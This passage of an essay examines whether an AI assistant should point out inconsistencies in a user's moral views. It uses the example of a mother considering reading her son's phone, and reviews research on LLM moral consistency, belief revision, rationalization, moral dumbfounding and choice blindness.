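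LSE's *New paper by Alex Voorhoeve and colleagues in Psychological and Behavioural Science* (2025) summarises the researchers' practical advice that people should ask others to scrutinise their moral views. This gives some support for an outside reviewer, since the mother is more likely to miss a conflict in her own views than someone else would be. But the experiments did not test AI, and because the cause of the effect is still largely unexplained, we can't tell whether a program would share a human reviewer's advantage. Participants had also been told to look for inconsistencies, whereas nobody has asked the assistant to check the mother's views. And a reviewer who spots more inconsistencies isn't necessarily right more often, since one who called every pair of judgments inconsistent would miss none but would also flag consistent pairs.

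### How steady the assistant's own judgment is

Deciding whether a difference between two cases is relevant takes moral judgment, and an assistant whose own verdicts change with the wording of a case would do this poorly.

Early chatbots were bad at answering moral questions consistently. Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *SaGE*, put paraphrased moral questions to eleven models, including GPT-4, and the best scored 0.681 on a measure where higher scores mean more consistency. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) still found contradictions in up to 78% of comparisons, but it tested three small, downloadable models that are much weaker than those behind the popular assistants.

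Stronger models usually give the same verdict when a scenario is reworded. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios. Every model gave the same verdict on at least nine of the ten pairs. The sample is small, but the improvement seems real. Disagreement between models was more common. The five were not unanimous on 21 of 100 scenarios, mostly ones on which philosophers also disagree. Letting the models reason before answering reduced these disagreements somewhat, though the evidence is weak. If the mother's case is one of the disputed kind, whether she hears about a conflict may depend on which company's assistant she uses.

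Changing who tells a story affects a model's moral verdict more than making small edits does. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested four models, now old, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Small edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, roughly the same rate as asking the same question twice. Retelling the same events from another point of view changed 24.3%. So a model could reach different conclusions from the mother's own account and a neutral account of "a parent who wants to check a phone". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also point out that models judge a dilemma as the user presents it, without looking into what is missing, which in the mother's case may be what justifies her.

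The most discouraging results come from changing the order in which two considerations are presented to a model. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, for example one involving physical harm and one involving disloyalty. They used the answers to rank seven kinds of violation, then repeated the process with each pair in reverse order. The results changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, physical harm fell from the worst violation to the second least serious.

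This was a strict test, because a ranking counted as changed even if only two neighbours swapped places. Wasson and colleagues also ran the models without letting them reason first, and they note that people show order effects too. GPT-5.2, the steadiest of the five models, gave the same result in three of six comparisons. Still, an assistant in the phone example might weigh the principle about privacy and the worry about the son differently depending on which it reads first.

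The evidence on whether models notice what matters in a case is more encouraging. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) had eight models list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. When they added distractions, including irrelevant details and unrelated chat histories, the content of the lists stayed much the same. An assistant faces similar distractions in a long conversation. However, the number of features listed often changed, and Kilov and colleagues measured the overall similarity of the lists, so two lists could count as very similar even if only one mentioned the single fact that makes the mother's case an exception.

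Steady verdicts might still come from imitation. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them for the right reasons. A model may copy the form of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. A fluent remark that two views are inconsistent is easy to copy, and the user will find it hard to tell whether the assistant considered how the cases differ. None of these studies asked models to decide whether a user was being inconsistent, and stronger models have come out since, so the studies give only indirect evidence about how well an assistant would do.

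### How many remarks would be mistaken

If most apparent conflicts in users' moral views are not real, even a fairly accurate assistant can be wrong about half the time when it points one out. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose an assistant comes across 1,000 apparent conflicts, of which 200 are real. That is roughly the share we would expect if each of the four conditions at the start of this section held two-thirds of the time, independently of the others, since (2/3)⁴ is about 0.2. The assistant flags 90% of the real conflicts and 20% of the other 800, so it makes 180 correct remarks and 160 mistaken ones. It has classified 82% of the apparent conflicts correctly, but 47% of its remarks are mistaken.

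Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption changed | Correct remarks | Mistaken remarks | Share mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 160 | 47% |
| It flags every real conflict | 200 | 160 | 44% |
| It flags 5% of the others instead of 20% | 180 | 40 | 18% |
| 500 of the 1,000 conflicts are real | 450 | 100 | 18% |

Catching the last 20 real conflicts hardly reduces the share of mistaken remarks. That share falls much further if the assistant raises fewer false alarms, or if it considers only situations where a conflict is more likely to be real. For example, it could ignore anything from role-play or a persuasive letter and compare only statements that the user made about her own life in the same conversation. It would then miss some real conflicts, including the mother's if her earlier remark came from another chat.

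The more of a user's moral remarks an assistant remembers, the more chances it has to see an inconsistency where there is none. An assistant that has stored 100 remarks can compare 4,950 pairs of them. If it wrongly flagged only one pair in a hundred, it would still raise about 50 false inconsistencies with a single user.

Whether 47% is too many depends on how harmful a mistaken remark is compared with a missed conflict, and on how the assistant words the remark. "You're being inconsistent" would be false in all 160 cases. The assistant could avoid making a false claim in those cases by saying "These two seem to conflict. Is there a difference I'm missing?", though the user would still have to stop and answer.

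## Genuine revision: when people change their moral views

If the assistant is right that the mother's views conflict, and she stops to answer, the best outcome would be genuine revision. But people also change their answers for worse reasons or for no reason, and the result can look the same, so it helps to have a test for each part of the definition.

A change rests on reasons if the person would not have made it without them. Suppose the mother decides that a parent may read a child's messages when the child is in danger. If she then learns that her son is safe and reads his messages anyway, the danger was not her reason. The change lasts if she still holds the new view after the conversation ends and her fear passes. It carries over if she applies it where she has no stake, for example when a neighbour wants to read his daughter's messages out of curiosity.

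Random change usually doesn't last, since people who switch sides on a dilemma one week are likely to switch again the next. Compliance doesn't last either. A user might agree with the assistant just to get on with the task, then act on her old view that evening. Psychologists worry about a similar problem called *experimenter demand*, in which participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. Someone who sees two of her own answers side by side can easily guess that they are supposed to match.

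A change can also last and carry over to other cases without resting on any good reason. The essay *You're allowed to be inconsistent*, from Minding Our Way, gives the example of Carol, who says a homeless person who steals $10,000 from a middle-class family should get five years. Asked about a banker who steals $10 million, she first thinks of ten years, but then remembers her earlier answer and says life. If she did this only to be consistent, without examining the two impulses, she may be a victim of what the essay calls "false consistency". Carol might keep her new answer for years and apply it to every banker, still only because it matches her answer about the homeless person.

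### Treating like cases alike

The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe in detail how noticing an inconsistency leads people to revise their moral views, a process they call *moral consistency reasoning*. They think people strongly dislike responding differently to cases they regard as alike in every morally relevant way, and that this dislike moves them to change one of the responses.

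Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, retells an example from the Second World War. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis, collapsed snow-blind at a family's door. The family began to nurse him, but the mother reluctantly concluded that they had to hand him over, because the Nazis would murder them all if they found him there. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the one in trouble. The thought of anyone giving up Marius repelled her, and she could find no relevant difference between him and Jan. The family decided to do all they could to rescue Jan.

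Marius described a second case instead of appealing to a principle, and his mother responded to it much more firmly than to the first. Campbell and Kumar call two such responses *practically inconsistent*, meaning that they would lead to incompatible actions if the two cases were the same. The responses need not contradict each other logically, because they are about different people.

Paulo sets out the process in five steps. He uses the philosopher Peter Singer's comparison between a child drowning in a nearby pond and a child starving in a distant country:

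1. The person responds quickly to each case. She must save the drowning child even if it ruins her clothes, but she may spend her spare money on luxuries instead of feeding the starving child.
2. Thinking more slowly, she notices that the cases are similar and her responses are not. She looks for a difference, such as distance.
3. She considers whether distance seems to matter morally. If it doesn't, she feels the inconsistency and wants to get rid of it.
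4. She either revises the response that now seems weaker or suggests another difference, for instance that many other people could feed the starving child.
5. If she has suggested another difference, she tests it on a new case and starts again. Singer imagined a pond surrounded by people who do nothing, and argued that their failure doesn't release her from helping.

The mother in the phone example has a conflict between a principle and a plan, whereas Campbell and Kumar focus on pairs of cases. But we can easily turn her conflict into a pair of cases by asking how she would have felt at sixteen if her own mother had secretly read her letters. She can't answer that by adding an exception to a rule, because nobody has mentioned a rule. Paulo points out that people usually face moral problems one at a time, so they have to remember or imagine a comparison, which takes effort and creativity.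 A friend or an assistant could supply the comparison.

The evidence that people reason this way is thin. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, found that Campbell and Kumar cite only three papers to show that such reasoning changes people's opinions. All three are about *order effects*, in which people judge a case differently depending on which case they read before it. In one of them, from 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman asked philosophers and non-philosophers about saving five people in a way that kills one. In some versions the one person dies through direct physical contact, such as a push, and in others he dies as a side effect. Participants rated the side-effect version about half a point worse on a seven-point scale if they had read a pushing version first. Campbell and Kumar think these participants saw no relevant difference between the versions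 and so judged the second like the first.

Rehren and Blunden reply that none of the three papers was meant to test this explanation, and that other researchers have offered plausible alternatives. Half a point is also a small shift if the aim is to explain how people went from accepting slavery to condemning it. They know of no research that shows whether changes of view caused by moral reasoning typically last.

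### A principle that gave way

One experiment did check for lasting change, though only over six hours. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) used the Transplant dilemma, in which the only way to save five dying patients is to kill one person for his organs. Almost everyone thinks killing him would be wrong. Yet most people also strongly agree that when lives are at stake, one should "always take whatever means necessary" to keep as many people as possible alive.

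In their first experiment, 195 people judged six short stories online. One group read the Transplant dilemma last, while the other read a story unrelated to morality instead. Everyone then used a slider to rate their agreement with the principle about saving lives, followed by five other statements. The slider had no numbers, which made it hard to remember an answer and repeat it later. After about six hours, 67 participants returned and rated the principle again without rereading the dilemma.

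Those who had read the dilemma agreed with the principle less. The gap between the groups was 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 six hours later, which psychologists would usually call medium to large. The second experiment, which 117 people completed, gave the same result. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had not read the dilemma would have given the higher rating 82% of the time at first and 80% after the delay (50% would mean no difference). The figure was 67% for participants who rated the principle only after the delay, and so had not been prompted to reconsider it while the dilemma was fresh.

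Experimenter demand seems unlikely to explain the change, because the unrelated stories and statements hid the purpose of the study. Horne and colleagues add that people rarely think back to an earlier problem unless reminded, so participants probably weren't adjusting their ratings to match a remembered verdict. Two-thirds of those who started never came back, but their first ratings did not differ reliably from those of the people who did. There is therefore some evidence that the change lasted. Participants didn't go on to judge new cases that the principle covers, so we don't know whether the change carried over to them.

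Participants had judged the transplant wrong, and they resolved the conflict by weakening the principle, though they may only have come to understand it better. Horne and colleagues acknowledge in a note that some participants might have first read "whatever means necessary" without thinking of acts like killing an innocent person, although they consider it quite plausible that people did think of them. A participant who had not thought of killing would lower her rating after reading the dilemma without changing any moral view. Similarly, if the mother never meant her sentence about private messages to cover her own child, adding an exception for parents would only bring her words into line with what she already believed. Finding that out would be useful to her, but it would clarify her view rather than revise it.

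Participants also had nothing at stake in the dilemma. Horne and colleagues expect that people with stronger convictions, especially ones they have expressed in public, might instead deny that their principle covers the case. If the mother's sentence comes from a complaint she signed and sent to her employer, she may find it easier to say that her son's phone is a different matter than to admit that "always" was too strong.

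### Seeing both views at once

People may hold inconsistent views because they have never thought about them at the same time, since nobody can check each belief against all the others. In *Do Whales Have Hair?*, Sommer and Lombrozo tested the idea that people make their beliefs consistent only when they have them in mind together. They gave 500 US adults sets of three related questions, such as whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals and whether all mammals have hair. When the questions came in that order, 20.5% of participants gave inconsistent answers. When the order was reversed, so that participants already had the relevant facts in mind by the last question, 8% did. Participants then saw all their answers together and could change them. Those who had been inconsistent were more likely to make changes, and about 70% of all changes were towards consistency.

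A second study, with 274 people, tested whether inconsistent answers reflect inconsistent beliefs. Some of its questions were easy to misread. For example, people may say that all ducks lay eggs because they are thinking of species of duck, and then say that male ducks don't. Among participants who gave inconsistent answers to questions like this, 87% blamed their interpretation of the question and 8% blamed a mistake in their answers. For questions like those about whales, 56% blamed their interpretation and 42% their answers. Some of the 56% may have been saving face. But if so many people think they misread a plain question about whales, an assistant should expect users to say "that's not what I meant" fairly often about morality, and to be right some of the time.

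People have little at stake in whether whales have hair. *Fallible but improvable* reports the closest moral equivalent. Its participants judged pairs of similar cases twice. The second time, one group saw the cases separately and another saw both on one screen. A third group also saw them together, but first had to review their earlier judgments and say whether those judgments were consistent.

| Second round | Average fall in inconsistency score | Inconsistent pairs fully resolved | Partly resolved | Unchanged | Further apart |
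|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One case at a time | 23% | 38% | 18% | 37% | 7% |
| Both cases together | 38% | 52% | 16% | 25% | 7% |
| Both together, after the consistency prompt | 48% | 51% | 15% | 29% | 5% |

Seeing the cases together clearly helped, but the benefit of the prompt is less certain. The difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant (p = .069). If the prompt had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. Participants who got the prompt also didn't completely resolve more of their inconsistencies. The prompt might help a little, but most of the improvement came without it. An assistant might therefore lose very little by putting the mother's earlier sentence next to her request without asking her whether she was being consistent.

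People who openly recognised that they had been inconsistent were more likely to reduce the inconsistency, but some corrected their judgments without ever admitting to a problem, and others admitted it and left their judgments alone. A user's reply is therefore a poor guide to whether their view has changed. The mother might write "good point, those do clash" and keep both views, or insist that there is no conflict and later quietly change her mind.

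The experiment took place in one short online session, so it can't show whether the changes lasted. Some participants who saw both cases together may also have guessed that their answers should agree. Such guessing is less likely in the group that saw the cases one at a time, and that group's inconsistency still fell by 23%.

It is unclear how much prompting people generally need to revise their views. In *Inconsistencies Among Beliefs as a Basis for Learning via Thought Experiments*, Bascandziev had 575 people with little scientific knowledge work through thought experiments that conflicted with their beliefs. They did not revise those beliefs on their own, but they did when asked to reason about what the thought experiments implied or when shown the inference. Horne and colleagues' participants, by contrast, lowered their agreement with a principle that nobody had drawn to their attention.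 The difference may be that a dilemma about killing a patient makes a conflict easier to feel, though that is a guess. If the mother sees no more connection between her two statements than between two facts about whales, she may well need someone to point out the connection.

### What a course in moral philosophy changed

Short experiments with hypothetical surgeons may tell us little about how people change their minds on eating meat or abortion. In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) followed 137 Princeton students through a semester of introductory moral philosophy and compared them with 62 students not taking the course. At the start and end of the semester, students rated the morality of controversial practices on a seven-point scale. They also rated how confident they were in each judgment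 and how much it rested on deliberation and on intuition. The analysis covered the twelve practices that the course had addressed.

The philosophy students' ratings moved 0.26 points further, in either direction, than the other students' ratings, and were more likely to cross from one side of the scale to the other. Views on eating meat and on spending money on luxuries changed most, while views on abortion hardly changed. The students don't seem to have been copying each other, because they agreed less at the end than at the beginning on the two issues that changed most. The instructor kept his own views private and disagreed with some of the shifts.

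The philosophy students reported deliberating more and relying less on intuition by the end of the semester. Their changes of view were associated only with the reduced reliance on intuition, while extra deliberation was associated with greater confidence. Oktar and colleagues suggest that arguments change moral views mainly by giving people grounds to doubt their first reactions. That would still count as changing one's mind for a reason, although doubting a first reaction doesn't settle what to believe instead.

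This explanation needs more support because the association was weak and relied on students' reports about their own thinking. Oktar and colleagues also had half of the philosophy students reflect each week on how intuition can bias judgment. This had almost no measurable effect, although the study may have been too small to detect one. The main finding, that students change their views when they spend a semester reading strong arguments on both sides, is better supported. But a single remark from an assistant about a phone is a much smaller intervention.

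The results for professional philosophers are discouraging for anyone who hopes that a career in philosophy does more than a semester of it to make people thoughtful about their moral views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* notes that the order in which scenarios appear also affects the judgments of philosophers, whose job includes noticing when someone treats like cases differently. In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported that philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection.

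Campbell and Kumar cite this same paper to support their account, since a philosopher who adjusts her second verdict to fit her first is, in a way, treating like cases alike. But if reading the cases in the other order would have led her to a different view, her view depends partly on the order and not just on reasons. The shifts in these studies are too small to show that philosophers never change their minds for good reasons. They do suggest that an assistant, which will usually quote the user's earlier statement first, may unintentionally favour it.

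### Becoming consistent in the wrong direction

A person can revise her moral views for reasons she thinks are good, hold to the new views, apply them in every case, and still be worse than before. Marius's mother could have answered that a family in Oslo would have to give him up too. She would have been consistent, but the Nazis would have captured Jan. Paulo makes a related point about how people describe a case. If the family saw Jan's situation as a case of helping someone in danger, surrendering him was wrong, but if they saw it as a case of protecting one's family, it might have been right.

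May, in *Moral Progress for Better Apes*, discusses the problem using Kumar and Campbell's explanation of why attitudes to gay people in the United States improved so quickly. They argue that as friends and relatives came out, many people who disapproved of gay people as a group discovered that they already loved some of them. These people could accept all gay people, reject all of them including their own children, or find a relevant difference between their children and the rest. Love made the last two options difficult. May thinks that if gay people had not already been trusted and loved members of so many communities, others might have ignored their suffering or resolved the inconsistency by rejecting them. The wish to be consistent gave people a motive to change their views, but affection largely determined which view they adopted.

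May also describes Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, notorious for condemning homosexuality. She gave up that view along with other deeply held beliefs, and credits people on Twitter who answered her arguments with kindness and respect. May allows that she may be an exception. Still, her change has lasted and reached well beyond a single issue, and it began in written exchanges with strangers. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes talking to a chatbot could do some good.

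A measure of consistency doesn't show whether someone's moral views have improved or got worse. Suppose that on the six-point scale in *Fallible but improvable*, 6 means that an act is entirely acceptable, and a participant gives two equally cruel acts a 2 and a 5. Changing the 5 to a 2 would lower her inconsistency score by the same amount as changing the 2 to a 5. A 48% drop in inconsistency could therefore include people who became more accepting of cruelty. Carol also had two ways to make her answers match. She could have given the homeless thief a shorter sentence, but she gave the banker a longer one.

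When a principle conflicts with a judgment about a case, it is hard to give a general rule for which to revise. Lerner et al. (2013) argue against favouring the principle by default, citing evidence that people often endorse false universal generalisations, such as "all ducks lay eggs". The mother's "always" could easily be one of these, and Horne and colleagues' participants also lost some confidence in an "always". But the participants had nothing to gain from their verdict on the transplant, whereas the mother badly wants to read the messages. A rule of favouring the case judgment would suit anyone tempted to do wrong, because they would always give up the principle that forbids it.

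Kumar and Campbell answer that accurate information guides the process. They argue that when people have true beliefs about the world and about those their actions affect, resolving inconsistencies tends to make their views more inclusive and egalitarian. Rehren and Blunden don't think the historical evidence establishes this. Better access to facts doesn't mean people learned them, and those who did may not be the ones who changed their moral views. The moral change may also have come first, since people who have become less prejudiced may be more willing to mix with other groups and learn about them. Education or personality could also have led to both the learning and the moral change.

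For a single decision, however, a fact could settle which way to go. If the mother learns that the man writing to her son is his new football coach, arranging practice times, she has a good reason to leave the phone alone that she could not have discovered by comparing her own views.

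## Rationalization: finding reasons to keep both views

Suppose the assistant points out the conflict and the mother replies, "Parents are an exception." She may have thought so all along, or worked it out just now by comparing her son's case with others. Or she may have already decided to read the messages and thought of the exception only when she needed a defence, in which case she is rationalizing.

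People who rationalize often believe what they say. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants often cited quality and personalization to explain when they wanted AI help with their emails, but neither concern predicted which emails they actually preferred help with. The researchers suggest that participants gave professionally acceptable reasons because they saw themselves as careful workers. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on confabulation (sincerely giving an inaccurate account of one's own reasons), describes how confabulating can lead people to adopt other badly supported beliefs. If the mother says she is looking because sixteen-year-olds can't judge danger, she may start to treat her son as less capable than he is.

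How she came by her reason determines whether she is rationalizing, but not whether the cases differ in a relevant way. A reason she thought up to defend her plan may still be a good one, just as a lawyer who is paid to win can find a sound argument. So an assistant that caught her rationalizing would not have shown that her plan is wrong. It would have reason to worry, though, that an exception that played no part in her decision probably won't limit what she does once she has the phone in her hand.

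People can also rationalize doing the right thing. She might drop the plan because she dreads an argument, and tell herself she did it out of respect for his privacy.

### Three tests

Nobody can directly observe whether a reason brought about a decision, but three questions help:

1. Would she apply the reason to other cases?
2. Would she have accepted it before she needed it?
3. Does it change when it stops being convenient?

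To test the first reason, suppose that she and the boy's father are separated, and that he, also a parent, wants to read the messages their son sends her. If she thinks he should be allowed to, she seems to mean what she said about parents. If she objects, she needs a narrower reason, such as that parents may look only to protect the child. She may have meant that all along, so one failed test is a reason to ask her again before suspecting her of rationalizing.

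The second question is what she would have said if a colleague had asked her, while she was complaining about her employer, whether a parent could check a child's phone. "Of course, that's different" would count in her favour, even if she hadn't had the exception in mind. She can't easily answer this now, because she will be guessing at her past opinion while wanting a particular result. An old remark to the assistant might help, such as that a friend was wrong to go through her daughter's texts. The test can also be unfair to people who have learned something. If a call from the school made her think about exceptions for the first time, her reason is new, but it did lead to her plan.

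The third takes longer. She might say that the exception holds because her son is a minor. When he turns eighteen, she says it holds for as long as he lives at home. When he moves out, she says a mother never stops being a mother. People often improve their reasons during an argument, and doing that once or twice is fine. But if she replaces every reason she gives up with another for the same conclusion, those reasons probably aren't why she holds the view.

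"Parents are an exception" can't pass or fail any of these tests because it doesn't explain what about parents matters. An assistant would learn more by asking her that than by asking whether she is sure. Only the first of the three tests is easy to use in a single conversation.

### Judging first and reasoning afterwards

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people normally reach moral judgments before they find reasons for them. In his *social intuitionist model*, a person has an immediate intuition that something is right or wrong, and this leads to a judgment. She reasons afterwards, mainly to justify the judgment to others. Other people's arguments can still change her mind, largely by prompting new intuitions. On this account, a mother who decided first and found her exception later would not be unusual.

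The best-known evidence for the model is *moral dumbfounding*, in which people keep a moral judgment they can't give a reason for. Haidt and two colleagues told students a story about an adult brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. At first, 20% of the students said this was OK. The others mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, and the interviewer replied each time that the story ruled these out. By the end, 32% said it was OK. Many of the rest said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong."

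According to *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the only evidence for dumbfounding for almost two decades was that one study, which had about 30 participants and never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) argued in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* that the students had reasons and that the interview had pushed them to drop those reasons. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable the story's claims were, from 0 to 100. The claim that sex would not harm the siblings' relationship averaged 25, and the claim that it would have no bad consequences averaged 20.

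They then repeated the interview with 28 other students, 21 of whom disapproved of the siblings' act. After hearing that no harm had occurred or would occur, none of the 21 changed their verdict, but most withdrew reasons they had given earlier. Fifteen chose the statement that they had no strong reason and just felt the act was wrong. Yet all 21 still believed that it would have bad consequences. Some had also withdrawn reasons that the interviewer's argument didn't refute, such as that the act *could* have caused harm. (Drunk driving is wrong even when the driver gets home safely.) When the interviewer pointed out the mismatch to 17 of them, all agreed that they should not have given up those reasons. Most said they had felt pressed to give them up, or thought they had to answer as if the story were true.

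In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who truly had no reason to object. They surveyed 53 students at intervals of several weeks and found 14 who believed both that the siblings had done no harm and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if someone is harmed. Four of the 14 had still said that the act was not OK. An interviewer asked these four to review their answers and pointed out the inconsistency if they didn't resolve it themselves. One withdrew her verdict on the siblings. Another gave up the principle that harmless acts are never wrong. A third explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks, so he had never been inconsistent. The fourth admitted the conflict and kept both views. Royzman and colleagues count him as the only dumbfounded person among the 53.

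Four people are too few to show how common each response is. But this is close to what an assistant would do if it raised a conflict, and the responses included two revisions and one case where the apparent conflict wasn't real.

Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020) that endorsing a reason does not show that it guided the judgment. Someone who picks "it could have harmed them" from a list may be using the list to rationalize. They required people to state the reason themselves and to apply it consistently in different situations, which is the first of the three tests above. Few participants met this standard, and some dumbfounding remained. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh and colleagues accept that dumbfounding may be less widespread than early reports suggested. They explain that people learn by habit to classify taboo acts as wrong without ever discussing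 why, and so have no explanation ready when someone asks.

That explanation makes dumbfounding look less like a fault. A person may have learned a sound moral rule in childhood and never have had to defend it. The interviews also show a weakness in the third test. The students stopped giving their reasons as soon as those reasons became inconvenient, which looks like rationalization, but most of the students still believed them. If an assistant rejects each reason the mother gives, she may stop giving them, but that doesn't mean she never had any.

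The participants in these experiments also had nothing to gain from a verdict on Julie and Mark. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of the field, points out that the large majority of the evidence for motivated reasoning concerns judgments about oneself. The mother is judging her own plan, so she has a stronger motive to rationalize than Haidt's students did.

### Defending a view one never held

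People sometimes give reasons for a moral opinion opposite to their own. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 volunteers in a park to rate 12 statements on a clipboard from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general moral principles, and the others rated issues then in the Swedish news. One statement was that governments ought to forbid large-scale surveillance of email as a means of fighting crime and terrorism.

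The researchers had lightly glued a slip of paper with some of the statements onto the first page. When a volunteer folded that page behind the clipboard, a stickier patch pulled the slip away and uncovered versions with the opposite meaning. The ratings didn't change, so a volunteer who had strongly agreed with forbidding surveillance now appeared to have strongly agreed with permitting it. The experimenter asked volunteers to read three statements aloud, two of them reversed, and explain their ratings. To prevent misunderstanding, the experimenter also restated each view as a question, beginning "so you do agree that...?"

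Participants noticed something wrong with 47% of the reversed statements, including those they mentioned only when the researchers explained the trick. When they noticed, they usually assumed that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. 69% of participants missed at least one of their two reversals. Three raters who didn't know the participants' original answers judged that 53% of them argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

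People missed 31% of the reversals even when they had chosen 1 or 9, the most extreme answers, and those who said they held strong moral views in general noticed no more of them than anyone else. Politically active volunteers were quicker to notice reversals on current issues than on general principles.

The experiment raises a problem for Haidt as well as for people who trust their own reasons. Hall and colleagues point out that if strong gut feelings produce moral judgments, a reversed statement should have felt wrong. *Is the Emotional Dog Blind to Its Choices?* tested a related prediction. Participants judged whether various acts were wrong and later reread some of the descriptions with their answers reversed. Some saw the false answer while rereading, and others saw it only afterwards, when they had had a chance to form a fresh intuition. Haidt's model suggested that the second group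 would reject the false answer more often, but the groups did not differ.

An assistant can produce the same situation by accident. Suppose its stored notes wrongly record that the mother believes parents may read anything their children write. If it asks her why she thinks so, she may give three good reasons. Her answer would seem to confirm the note, and the assistant could later quote her own arguments back to her. It could also invent a conflict by mistakenly telling her that she once opposed all parental monitoring. She might explain how her new plan differs from that view, even though she never held it, and her explanation would look like an admission that the conflict was real.

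In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found an even higher rate of missed reversals when people judged text written by AI. Fifty people chose the better of two AI responses, and on some trials the next page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of 200 such swaps. One person who had preferred an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star then praised the other response as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet. These people had no stake in the answers, so the figure probably overstates how easily people would accept a false account of their moral views. But Wu also cites an experiment in which misreporting people's political attitudes back to them in this way shifted how they intended to vote. If an assistant misstates a user's view, the user might therefore come to hold the misstated view.

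Quoting the mother's exact words is safer than summarizing them, provided the assistant copies them correctly. It would also help to ask "Is that still your view?" before asking her to explain or defend it. Neither step is a complete safeguard, since Hall's volunteers had the false statement in front of them and the experimenter checked it with them aloud.

### Facts that follow the verdict

So far the mother has defended her plan with a moral exception. She could also keep her principle almost intact by changing what she believes about the facts. If she thinks secret reading is acceptable only in an emergency, she may become more certain that there is one.

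The psychologists Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto reported evidence of this in 2012. They asked 1,567 people about controversial policies, including the death penalty and teaching high-school students about condoms. Pacific Standard's *Red ‘Facts,’ Blue ‘Facts’* describes the participants as visitors to Haidt's website. They rated how right or wrong each policy was regardless of its consequences, then estimated its costs and benefits. As Liu, Wojcik and Ditto recount in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, the more immoral people thought a policy was in itself, the more harm and the less good they expected from it. Few people thought a policy was wrong but effective, or right but costly.

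This could simply mean that people judge policies by their results. To test this explanation, Liu and Ditto measured people's beliefs about the death penalty before and after they read an essay arguing that it was inherently right or inherently wrong. Neither essay mentioned deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other consequence. The essays changed readers' moral views, and their factual beliefs shifted to match. People who came to see executions as more immoral also came to think that executions prevented less crime and killed more innocent people.

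Some readers may have reasoned that a side with good moral arguments is probably right about the facts too. That would be a weak inference, but not quite rationalization. Even so, they had learned nothing about executions that could justify changing their estimates.

People can also find convenient support by imagining how things could have gone, as Effron et al. (2024) describe in *Motivated counterfactual thinking and moral inconsistency*. They can choose which alternative to imagine, whether to focus on its similarity to reality or its difference, and how much weight to give it. The mother can picture a stranger meeting her son at the station because she didn't look, but she could equally picture her son discovering what she did and never confiding in her again. Both outcomes are possible, but imagining either one is not evidence that it will happen.

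This makes the first two tests less reliable. She might sincerely apply "only in an emergency" to every parent, and have believed it for years, but decide what counts as an emergency based on her wish to look. It would be more useful to ask what she has seen or heard, and what she would expect to see if her son were safe. She can answer those questions about her son without defending her character.

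### Reminding people of their principles

If people rationalize because they lose sight of their standards, reminding them should help. In *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices*, Bruton, Brown and colleagues (2019) tested whether such a reminder would deter 201 scientists from practices that fall short of fraud, such as changing a study's design to please its funder.

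Half the scientists spent three to five minutes writing about how they tried to model integrity in their work and how this fitted their core ethical standards. The others wrote about why fabrication, falsification and plagiarism are wrong. Everyone then rated 15 questionable practices. The researchers measured rationalization with three questions about why the scientists might engage in these practices. All the scales ran from 1 to 7.

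| Average rating | Wrote about their own standards | Wrote about misconduct | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| How defensible the practices are | 3.01 | 2.94 | .546 |
| Willingness to engage in them | 2.83 | 2.63 | .134 |
| Rationalization | 2.71 | 2.34 | .074 |

The reminder did not make scientists less accepting of the practices. Bruton and colleagues suggest that it may have increased rationalization, but the increase was not statistically significant, so the evidence is weak. Their explanation is that people allow themselves small lapses as long as they can still think of themselves as good, and that writing about their own integrity makes this easier.

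The study is limited evidence about surfacing. Both groups wrote about ethics, so we can't tell from the comparison whether a reminder is better than none. More importantly, the scientists described themselves as consistent and then rated the practices, without anyone telling them that their standards conflicted with anything. An assistant would come closest to this if it began by telling the mother how much she obviously cares about privacy. If Bruton and colleagues are right about self-image, this tactful compliment might make it easier for her to go ahead. Leaving it out could make her more defensive, so an assistant may have to choose between the two risks.

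### How earlier judgments limit later ones

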